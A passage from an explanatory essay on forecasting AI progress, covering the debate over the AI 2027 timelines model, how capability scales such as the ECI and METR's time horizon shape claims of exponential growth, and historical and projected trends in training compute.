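Lifland answered this in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) by arguing that the doubling time should depend on how capable the AI is. A forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also start with a longer doubling time, so that it falls to its original value by the time the horizon reaches 15 minutes. There are about 36 doublings between 15 nanoseconds and 15 minutes, so under the 10% rule the first would take about 16 years. This avoids the absurd result, but it makes the rule a claim about which tasks are hard, and that claim needs evidence about tasks.

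titotal found the evidence for this particular curve weak, and illustrated the problem with two curves that fit METR's data almost equally well. Both have three adjustable numbers and a current horizon of 9.5 minutes. On one, each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the last. On the other, the growth rate rises in a straight line. The first predicts an infinite horizon by 2030, while the second predicts a horizon of a few months. This is the disagreement in the speeding-up example above, found in real data.

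Another chart showed six defensible forecasts from the same data, including a faster exponential, METR's original trend and a curve that levels off. They reached Jurkovic's threshold between mid-2026 and 2031, or never. The response agreed with this point and said the section would have suited the project's own blog, but it still favoured an explicit model over intuition alone.

They also stood by super-exponential growth, mainly because a time horizon measures AI against people. An AI system that could do everything people can do, at any length and with a high enough success rate, would have an infinite horizon. To become infinite in a finite time, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. titotal objected that an infinite horizon, taken literally, refers to a task that would take a person infinite time. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog similarly objected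 that even a godlike AI is a finite system, so its horizon might grow from 100 years to 10,000 but would always be finite.

Lifland replied that this kind of objection treats the horizon as a measure of a task's inherent difficulty, when METR's measure compares AI with people. Lifland imagined human coders running 100 times faster. If one of them can make 100 attempts at a task, a chance of about 1.6% per attempt is enough to get at least one success 80% of the time. The example makes very long horizons plausible, but it assumes that the coder can reliably recognise a correct answer.

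Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that checking also matters in practice. On software tasks whose results are easy to check, an AI system can keep noticing and recovering from its mistakes, so beyond some task length each doubling is easier than the last. The article argues that AI is already well into this stage on such tasks. This claim is narrower than the one in *AI 2027*, and it leaves open what happens on work that is hard to check.

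Even if the horizon eventually becomes infinite, we can't infer much from that about when the doubling times start to shrink. Judging from coding, Lifland thought the effect becomes substantial for tasks lasting weeks to months, and that the 10% rule was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. Lifland kept the formula after finding no better one that was equally simple, but changed the central estimate from 10% per doubling to 8%. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, this moves the singularity from 45 months away to 56. A published chart of the forecast had used 15%, which would put it 30 months away.

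titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI was multiplying the speed of research by about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that AI was slowing research down. This led to a bug in the code. Lifland had estimated that AI multiplied research speed by 1.1 at the start and would multiply it by 8.5 by the time of the superhuman coder. The code made this multiplier grow by a constant percentage per unit of progress, which put it at 3.06 halfway. Lifland had meant to apply the constant percentage to the excess over 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives 1.87 halfway. Both versions have the same start and end, and the choice between them moved the median date by about nine months.

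### What the AI Futures Project changed

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025. In the original, whether doubling times would shrink was set at the start of each simulation. In the new version, they became increasingly likely to start shrinking as the horizon grew, and the amount of shrinkage was uncertain. titotal thought this odder than the original, because doubling times now eventually shrank in about 90% of simulations, in many of them after a delay that the recent speed-up in METR's data couldn't justify. The largest change to the median date came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months. The new rule for shrinking doubling times added five. With every fix included, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

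The first new data were too imprecise to show which curve was right. In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's 80%-success horizon at 25 minutes. Starting from 15 minutes in March, the horizon would have reached 33 minutes with shrinking doubling times, 32 minutes with a constant 4.5-month doubling time, and 25 minutes on the older seven-month trend. METR's 95% confidence interval, 8 to 65 minutes, included all three.

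In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) replaced the old model with one in which each doubling of the horizon requires less additional "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) than the last. The forecast date therefore also depends on how fast companies add chips and researchers, both of which grow more slowly in future in the model. With median settings, the forecast for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before then. Only 0.6 years came from horizons at 80% success growing more slowly than predicted.

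Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, also ran the new model with a purely exponential horizon. This delayed the forecast for full automation of coding by five years, to 2034, but with the more recent doubling time of about four months, the exponential version forecast it for 2030. He preferred the super-exponential on theoretical grounds, but was inclined not to treat the recent speed-up as evidence for it, because other benchmarks that nobody expects to be super-exponential had sped up too. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

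Early in 2026, progress did look slower than the scenario. According to the blog Second Thoughts, progress in the project's own grading was at 65% of the predicted pace overall, but the boost AI gave its developers' work was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the graders later replied that leading AI companies' revenue had overtaken the prediction. In August, the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added methods for forecasting coding automation that used revenue and the boost to developers' work alongside the time horizon, but its dates moved only slightly earlier.

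The larger change came in November, after METR studied research at Anthropic from the inside. METR estimated that AI progress there was running at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher", able to replace a company's entire human research staff, during 2027. Mowshowitz reports that Lifland's median had previously been around 2030.

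For this update, they compared extrapolations of several quantities. A straight line through AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, gave July or September 2027. An exponential through developers' own reports of how much AI boosts their work gave the middle of 2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. Requiring the runs to also match a smaller effect, 1.2 times, in May 2026 moved the date later. The choice of what to extend still changed the date by more than a year, although every method gave an earlier date than most of the team had expected in the summer.

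The evidence behind the update has gaps. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the company redacted the most important evidence as commercially sensitive. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam claims that real work is falling further behind forecasts such as *AI 2027*. His claim rests partly on OpenAI's internal data from June to October 2026 on the length of tasks that AI completes with 80% success.

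## Exponential growth of what? How the choice of scale decides the answer

Unlike a population or a sum of money, AI capability has no obvious unit, so someone has to choose how to measure it before anyone can say whether it has doubled. The same progress can look exponential, steady or flattening depending on that choice.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale ranks things without measuring the gaps between them. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who beat whom but not by how much.

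An interval scale also has equal steps. Calendar years are an example, since 1900 to 1950 is as long as 1950 to 2000. But their starting point is a convention, so the year 2000 isn't twice the year 1000. In the Hebrew calendar, the same years are roughly 5760 and 4760.

A ratio scale, such as length, money or duration, has equal steps and a true zero. A 20-metre rope is twice as long as a 10-metre one, and the ratio is the same in feet.

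| Claim | Scale it needs |
|---|---|
| Model B is better than model A | Ordinal |
| This year's gain was smaller than last year's | Interval |
| The relative growth rate is falling | Ratio |
| Capability doubles every six months | Ratio |

The relative growth rate is x′/x. Changing the unit multiplies x′ and x by the same number, so the growth rate stays the same. Moving the zero point adds a constant to x but doesn't affect x′, so the growth rate changes. For example, GPT-5 scores 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ECI. On the scale that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and 1.97, which makes the gap 46% or 35%.

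An interval scale, which has no true zero, can show that a quantity's gains are growing exponentially, but not how long the quantity itself takes to double. If a thermometer reads 20, 21, 23, 27 and 35°C at hourly intervals, the temperature isn't doubling, but its hourly gains of 1, 2, 4 and 8 degrees are. The gains also double when measured in Fahrenheit.

Even on a scale with a true zero, the doubling time depends on the quantity measured. If the side of a square doubles every year, its area doubles every six months. In general, raising an exponential to the power p multiplies its growth rate by p.

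### One history on three scales

Suppose a capability index rises by ten points a year, and the time horizon doubles with every five points. Suppose also that the same models' scores on a benchmark follow an S-shaped curve, reaching 50% when the index is at 120. Five points per doubling is roughly the relationship Epoch AI found between the ECI and METR's time horizon when it launched the index. The other numbers are invented.

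| Year | Capability index | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 minute | 2% |
| 1 | 110 | 4 minutes | 12% |
| 2 | 120 | 16 minutes | 50% |
| 3 | 130 | 1 hour 4 minutes | 88% |
| 4 | 140 | 4 hours 16 minutes | 98% |
| 5 | 150 | 17 hours 4 minutes | 99.8% |

The index rises in a straight line and the horizon quadruples every year. The benchmark score rises quickly and then levels off, gaining 38 points in year 3 and less than 2 in year 5, because the test has almost no questions left that the models can't answer. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that progress had stopped.

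Real charts show the same contrast. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) in September 2024. At five points per doubling, this means the time horizon doubles about every four months.

### How the ECI turns scores into capability

The ECI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

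score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The number α sets how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. With α at 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the benchmark's difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three. Each one-unit step is, by assumption, an equal gain in capability.

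C, D and α are not observed directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates them by finding the values that together best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Many sets of values fit equally well, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving every α. The paper therefore has to fix a zero and a unit, and it uses the WinoGrande benchmark to set both.

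The fit does not use release dates, so it does not force capability to rise steadily. Even so, the capability of the best models rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 of the original units a year.

### How METR turns successes into a time horizon

For most tasks, METR sets the length at the geometric mean of the times that successful human attempts took. Where it has no reliable times, it relies mostly on expert estimates. Each AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits

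probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the task's length and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β), or a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1.

The 50% chance is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. METR reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at around a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

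This equation has the same form as the ECI's, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. The logarithm of the horizon therefore behaves like capability, and a fixed gain in capability multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that its capability scores tracked the logarithm of METR's horizons fairly closely (R² = 0.85). A gain of 0.55 units, about a year's progress, multiplied the horizon by 7.6.

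A fixed gain in raw score also becomes a doubling of the time horizon because of the mix of tasks. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours. Going from one second to 20 hours takes just over 16 doublings. If tasks were spread evenly over those doublings, each doubling would contain about 6% of them, and a model that solved another 6% of the suite would double its horizon.

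The estimates for the best models are rough. METR (2026) tried about a dozen ways of fitting the curve for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, and the resulting 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5. The choice of tasks mattered more, often shifting a horizon by a factor of 2 in either direction.

### Lewis's argument against every existing scale

In *General capability* (August 2026), Gregory Lewis argues that nobody has a good vertical axis for charting AI capability. A chart of the ECI suggests steady improvement, while a chart of time horizons suggests an approaching singularity, but Lewis argues that they are essentially the same picture on different scales.

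Lewis began with the raw score on METR's tasks, which is the percentage that models complete. Plotted against time, this score looks much like the logarithm of the models' horizons. One doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6% of score, close to the figure for evenly spread tasks. A steady climb in the score therefore appears as exponential growth in the horizon.

That alone doesn't make the exponential an illusion, because METR measured the human times independently, and success could have turned out to depend on task length in some other way. Lewis therefore proposed that the time a person needs grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task relative to the person's ability. An adult who knows the times tables can answer a multiplication question in a moment, while a child has to work it out. The same adult might need weeks with the textbooks to answer a question from a doctoral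 exam in mathematics, and a doctoral student far less. Few people would say the student is thousands of times better at mathematics. Studies of human response times also find that a more able person takes the same fraction of another person's time across many tasks.

If this is right, an exponentially rising horizon may reflect steady progress in ability. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its contractors on tasks taken from maintaining METR's code, which offers some support. But the engineers already knew the code, so the gap may be due as much to familiarity as to ability.

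Lewis then asked what would follow if capability were proportional to the time horizon. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. The 426 minutes gained in one version update would then be a greater advance than the 293 minutes gained from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

These two numbers are a weak example, because METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and its horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR used only its private tasks. With that figure, the gain over 293 minutes would be 138 minutes, which is less than half of the earlier total. Lewis acknowledged the uncertainty and pointed out that the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 has the same implication with better data. The implication follows from exponential growth anyway, because each doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth combined.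 People accept this in a bank balance, and it seems strange here only if they already think that capability and task length are different things, which was Lewis's point.

The same criticism applies to the ECI. Its steps are equal only because it assumes a logistic curve, and other curves fit the scores about as well. Lewis accepted that swapping one common curve for another would hardly change the overall results. A more serious problem is that the method assumes the same shape of curve for every benchmark, whether it tests chess puzzles or software engineering. Without that assumption, the scores give only a ranking. In the original study, the researchers estimated that capability may have risen twice as much from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the earlier step more impressive. They suggested that sparse data on the older models might explain the mismatch.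 Lewis saw no reason to expect the intervals to match people's impressions.

### Did the 2024 acceleration come from the tests?

Epoch AI found that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) became 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon became 40% faster in October of that year. Lewis suggested that the two measures might share a flaw, in which case their agreement would not be independent confirmation that progress sped up.

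METR's suite combines several sets of tasks. The shortest tasks, about a quarter of the total, are single steps such as choosing the right file. Most of the rest require many steps, and a small improvement in reliability has a much larger effect on them. If a model's success rate per step rises from 95% to 98%, it gains 3 percentage points on a one-step task. On a task of 20 steps, all of which must succeed, its chance of success rises from 36% to 67%. Steady improvement in reliability could therefore raise the score slowly while models are working through the short tasks, and faster once they reach the long ones. Lewis found that the score began to rise faster at about 25%, where the short tasks run out.

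This would also explain an odd result in METR's review of its methods. METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This strictly improved the model's results, but its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. With no failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could drop more steeply, and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

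For the ECI, Lewis pointed to the many benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning that appeared from 2024 onward, at the same time as reasoning models. On average, these newer benchmarks separated models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. Lewis called the evidence far from conclusive, because the ECI's method is designed to account for differences in sharpness and may have done so correctly.

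A later analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), found another uneven stretch in METR's scale. It dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need to do it. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost linearly elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

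If this were the main cause of the acceleration, horizons should have grown quickly through the easy stretch and then more slowly. In Lee's figures, growth sped up instead. The horizon rose tenfold in 21 months, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. It then rose 18-fold in 14 months, to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure is very uncertain, but the easy stretch alone can't account for this pattern. Lewis's explanation is harder to rule out, because if long tasks separate models more sharply, the line would stay steep for as long as models were working through them.

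### Replies to Lewis

The most direct reply is that the time horizon doesn't need to measure capability in some deeper sense. Time has a true zero and real multiples, as Lewis agreed, and people care about it for its own sake. Employers, for example, pay for labour by the hour. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called human time the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive, though Cotra works at METR and did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. On this view, "the horizon doubles every four months" is a meaningful claim, whether or not it is true, but it becomes doubtful when someone shortens it to "AI is getting exponentially better".

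The claim must still specify the kind of task. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. If this ratio stays constant, the horizons differ in length but have the same doubling time.

Errors in the human times work the same way. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Doubling times could change more if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, because the measured times would then be too short by a factor that grows with difficulty. For example, if measured times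 grew only as the 0.8 power of the times that one consistent group would take, the measured doubling time would be 25% too long. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

In the comments on Lewis's essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, one commenter wrote that the ECI and the time horizon express the same thing in different units, so linear progress in one is exponential progress in the other. This supports Lewis's comparison of the two charts. Epoch AI treats them much the same way, taking the logarithm of the time horizon before testing it and the ECI for acceleration. Another commenter wrote that nearly everyone who works on these measures already agrees with Lewis.

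Even temperature may not have one correct scale. One degree matters far more to an engineer cooling a quantum computer to near absolute zero than to someone heating a room. Scientists can still use temperature to make good predictions because they check which outcomes it predicts and where it fails. Researchers could come to trust a measure of AI in the same way, without settling what capability "really" is.

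Lewis thought money might be the least bad measure, because it is tied to something people want. Money has a true zero, but that doesn't make its trends safe to extend. One commenter noted that extrapolating Anthropic's revenue would have it equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

METR has also tried a scale in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a human expert achieve the same improvement. METR tested how well six models could speed up the training of a small language model, and estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300. The oldest models made no real progress. A rise from zero has no relative growth rate, so forecasters need at least two results above zero to calculate a doubling time.

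### Logarithmic returns on exponential inputs

The AI commentator Vladimir Nesov argues that it is more accurate to call AI progress linear. Developers get roughly logarithmic returns on resources such as computing power: each doubling of resources brings about the same improvement. But they have been increasing those resources exponentially. Write C for capability and R for resources. If C = a + k ln R and R = R₀ · e^(gt), then

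C = a + k ln R₀ + kgt

which is a straight line with slope kg. Nesov meant this as a rough description, and "capability" here means something like the scores on most benchmarks before they near their maximum.

On this argument, progress can keep seeming to plateau without actually doing so. Each improvement takes more resources than the last, but the line keeps rising as long as resources grow exponentially. If their growth slowed to a third of its present rate, the line would be a third as steep, and an improvement that now takes two and a half years would take seven or eight. Nesov expects investment to grow more slowly from around 2029 to 2032, after which cheaper chips would drive slower progress.

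On a time-horizon scale, growth in the same scenario is exponential throughout. If the horizon doubles with each fixed gain in C, it grows as a power of R, so it grows exponentially when R does. Slower growth in resources would make each doubling take three times as long. People looking at the two charts could correctly describe this slowdown as either smaller yearly gains or a longer doubling time.

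A common objection is that economic value is the natural scale for a technology, and that AI's value is rising exponentially. Nesov replies that sales of any successful new technology grow exponentially at first, so this growth is weak evidence of how AI itself improves. The objection does show why the argument can't establish that progress is "really" linear, since the argument depends on a measure of C that counts each doubling of resources as an equal step.

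### What survives a change of scale

If we replace a measure with another that always rises when the first does, the models stay in the same order and reach a given level on the same date, if they reach it at all. For example, the horizon reaches eight hours on the same day that its logarithm reaches the logarithm of eight hours.

Changing the scale doesn't change the time between two such dates either. By Lee's figures, the best horizon took 14 months to go from 40 minutes to 12 hours. But whether that increase counts as four doublings, 680 minutes or a quarter of METR's tasks depends on the scale. A doubling time is also the time between two dates, but it depends on the scale because which levels are a doubling apart does.

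Claims about the shape of the curve depend on the choice of scale. A suitable change of scale can turn an exponential into a straight line, a gradual slowdown into a speed-up, or growth toward a ceiling into growth without limit. It can also move an inflection point or reverse which of two improvements is larger. In the invented history, the benchmark score approaches a ceiling of 100%, while the index has no ceiling.

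A sudden change of speed is an exception. If progress abruptly becomes twice as fast, the line gets abruptly steeper at that date on every smoothly related scale, because the conversion between scales is almost the same just before and just after. The 2024 acceleration could therefore be an artefact only if it was gradual, or if the scale changes abruptly, as Lewis proposed it does where METR's short tasks meet its long ones.

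Forecast dates are less certain than past ones because they depend on the scale on which the forecaster draws a straight line. In the invented history, the horizon rises from 64 to 256 minutes during year 4. It will reach 1,024 minutes in four more years if it keeps gaining 192 minutes a year, but in only one if its logarithm keeps rising at the same pace.

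## What makes exponential growth slow down or speed up?

When we extend a straight line on a chart, we assume that the factors that produced it, usually several, will continue. The compute used to train an AI model depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they are and how long training lasts. The model's ability also depends on its algorithms. Each of these factors has its own growth rate, and the growth of the result depends on how they combine.

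### Products, sums and bottlenecks

When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Suppose training compute grows 4-fold a year, and better algorithms make each operation 3 times as effective every year. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 12-fold a year. That is 2 doublings a year from compute plus 1.58 from algorithms, or one doubling every 3.3 months. If compute growth drops to 2-fold a year while algorithms keep improving at the same rate, effective compute grows 6-fold a year and doubles every 4.6 months, which is slower but still exponential.

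The reciprocals of doubling times add in this way, but the doubling times themselves don't. In the example, compute doubles every 6 months and algorithmic efficiency every 7.6 months, so their product doubles faster than either. If compute's doubling time rises from 6 months to 12, the product's doubling time rises by less than 40%.

Epoch AI has split the growth in training compute into three factors. For the leading models since 2018, hardware speed grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and the length of training by 1.53. Multiplied together, these give 3.6, a little below the 4.2 measured directly for compute, because some models are missing data for one or more factors. Counted in doublings, extra chips supplied about 40% of the growth and longer training about a third.

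Growth in training compute can slow when training runs stop getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that the length of runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020 and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, a limit they would reach around 2027. If compute is growing 5-fold a year and runs stop getting longer, it would grow 3.6-fold a year instead, and its doubling time would rise from 5.2 months to 6.5. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

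When quantities add, the growth rate of the total is the average of their growth rates, weighted by size:

(x′ + y′)/(x + y) = gₓ · x/(x + y) + g_y · y/(x + y)

When parts of a total grow exponentially at different rates, the fastest part makes up more and more of the total, so the total's growth rate rises towards that part's rate. If 90% of a company's computing power doubles every year and the other 10% quadruples, the total initially grows at 1.1 doublings a year. Its growth rate reaches 1.5 after a little over three years, when the two parts are equal, and 1.99 after ten. The line on a logarithmic chart bends upwards even though neither part has sped up. The rate never passes 2 doublings a year, so this isn't super-exponential growth.

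When the scarcest input limits output, growth can slow even if every input keeps growing at a constant rate. Suppose a data centre's chips grow 4-fold a year and its power supply 2-fold, but it starts with 8 times as much power as the chips need. Its working computing power grows 4-fold a year for three years, until the spare power runs out, and 2-fold a year after that. Someone who tracked only the output would not have seen the slowdown coming.

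### The growth of training compute

Training compute is the best-documented case in AI of a doubling time that got longer. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, published in 2018, found that the compute used to train prominent systems had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, had used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image-recognition system from the start of the series. OpenAI chose well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate how much. OpenAI expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon.

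The trend in training compute seemed to end almost at once. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, while the trend implied about ten doublings. GPT-3, the biggest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017.

In 2022 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned that the growth of the past decade could not last long and that a slowdown might already have begun. It cited the expense of training, the limited supply of AI chips, and the data congestion that very large models caused between processors. CSET doubted that developers could overcome all three problems well enough to keep up the old rate.

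The same year, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, assembled 123 systems, compared with 15 in OpenAI's original analysis. They found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months from then to 2022. They also thought that a separate group of very large models had appeared in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, and doubled only about every 10 months. They based that estimate on 16 models and had initially sorted models into the group by intuition.

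They then checked how much of the disagreement with OpenAI came from the choice of models. From AlexNet to the end of 2017, their data gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's result. From then until early 2022, it was 4.5 months. A single line through the whole period gave 5.7 months, which is slower than either part. This is because the fitted line for the first part ends at about 10²¹ operations, pulled up by the AlphaGo systems, and the line for the second starts about 20 times lower. A single line fitted across that drop is flatter than either of the two. Without the very large models, the doubling time was 4.5 months before the end of 2017 and 4.2 months after, so growth did not slow down.

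Epoch AI returned to the question in 2024, looking at models that were among the ten largest when they came out, and found that growth slowed to 4.2-fold a year after 2018. The analysis left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used most of their compute on simulated games. With those two included, growth after the break was 3.3-fold a year, a doubling every 7 months. The break could have come anywhere from late 2016 to the summer of 2019. One possible explanation for the slowdown is that early experiments were small compared with the chips available, so developers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters.

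Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives the newest figure, which is growth of 5-fold a year for leading language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is 4-fold to 6-fold, or a doubling every 4.6 to 6 months. Developers have published little about their largest models since early 2025, so the latest part of the trend is less certain.

| Models counted | Years | Doubling time |
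|---|---|---|
| 15 well-known systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months |
| Largest single model | 2018–2020 | More than 2 years |
| All milestone systems | 2010–2022 | 5.6 months |
| Very large systems only | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months |
| Ten largest at release, with AlphaGo | 2018–2024 | 7.0 months |
| Ten largest at release, without AlphaGo | 2018–2024 | 5.8 months |
| Leading language models | 2020–2026 | 5.2 months |

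The apparent rise in doubling time, from 3.4 months to more than two years, was mostly an effect of the AlphaGo systems. They came near the end of OpenAI's series, making earlier growth look steep, and at the start of the next comparison, making later growth look as if it had stopped. Even without them, there is good evidence that growth at the frontier slowed around 2018. It then settled at a doubling time of between five and six months, with no further slowdown in these figures since 2020. This is the simplest kind of slowing exponential, with a break and then a lower steady rate. The difference matters to forecasters because, over eight years, doubling every 3.4 months gives almost 900 times as much growth as doubling every 5.2 months.

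Training compute figures also cover only the final training run. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though the final run for its new flagship model was smaller than the one before. If developers move compute from final runs into experiments, these figures can flatten while total investment keeps growing.

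### What would happen if compute growth slowed?

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives two reasons to expect slower growth in compute. Larger projects take longer to go from first plans to product, and investors facing bills of hundreds of billions of dollars will want to see returns on one step before they pay for the next.

Leading companies may also run into a bottleneck like the one in the data-centre example. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the two companies quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third a year. Starting from 20%, it would pass 80% within five years and reach 100% soon afterwards. Their compute could then grow only as fast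 as the world's, so its doubling time would lengthen from 6 months to 7.6. For the two companies to keep quadrupling their compute after that, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

Growth in the world's AI computing power may be slowing. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. The world's stock of chips is roughly the sum of past sales, so although it tripled in 2025, its growth will slow towards 2.5-fold a year if sales keep growing at that rate. The leading companies hadn't slowed much by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Anthropic's compute spending as growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's as growing 3-fold.

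What slower compute growth would do to capability depends on whether algorithms keep improving at their old pace. In the 12-fold example they did. However, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model around this. They write A for the efficiency of algorithms and E for the compute spent on experiments, and assume

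A′ ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

where the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A positive β means that improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. It can be steady only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

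Algorithmic progress therefore slows in proportion to compute growth. In the example, compute growth fell from 4-fold to 2-fold a year, which halved its growth rate. If algorithmic progress had slowed in proportion, its growth rate would also have halved, from 3-fold to 1.7-fold a year. Effective compute would then have grown 3.5-fold a year instead of 6-fold, doubling every 6.7 months instead of every 4.6.

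The last step is from effective compute to the time horizon. Since both the horizon and OpenAI's compute had grown exponentially, Whitfill and colleagues inferred that the horizon is a power of effective compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon. They tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but differ in size. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, at a similar slope in both families. At their estimated slope, doubling training compute with fixed algorithms lengthens the horizon by about 37%. They didn't consider this decisive, because they had only two families and the line flattened somewhat at the top.

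The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under this forecast, models reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% success, they reach it seven years later than on the old trend.

A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones because more of the growth needed to reach them happens at the slower rate. Suppose a quantity doubles every six months for two years and every twelve months after that. A milestone four doublings away arrives on time, one six doublings away arrives a year late, and one twelve doublings away arrives four years late. Requiring a higher success rate also puts a milestone more doublings away.

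When Whitfill and colleagues also counted the labour of human researchers, which could keep growing during a compute slowdown, halving compute growth cut the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Allowing for the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data made the delays much longer, with the one-week horizon coming seven years late, compared with two in the main forecast.

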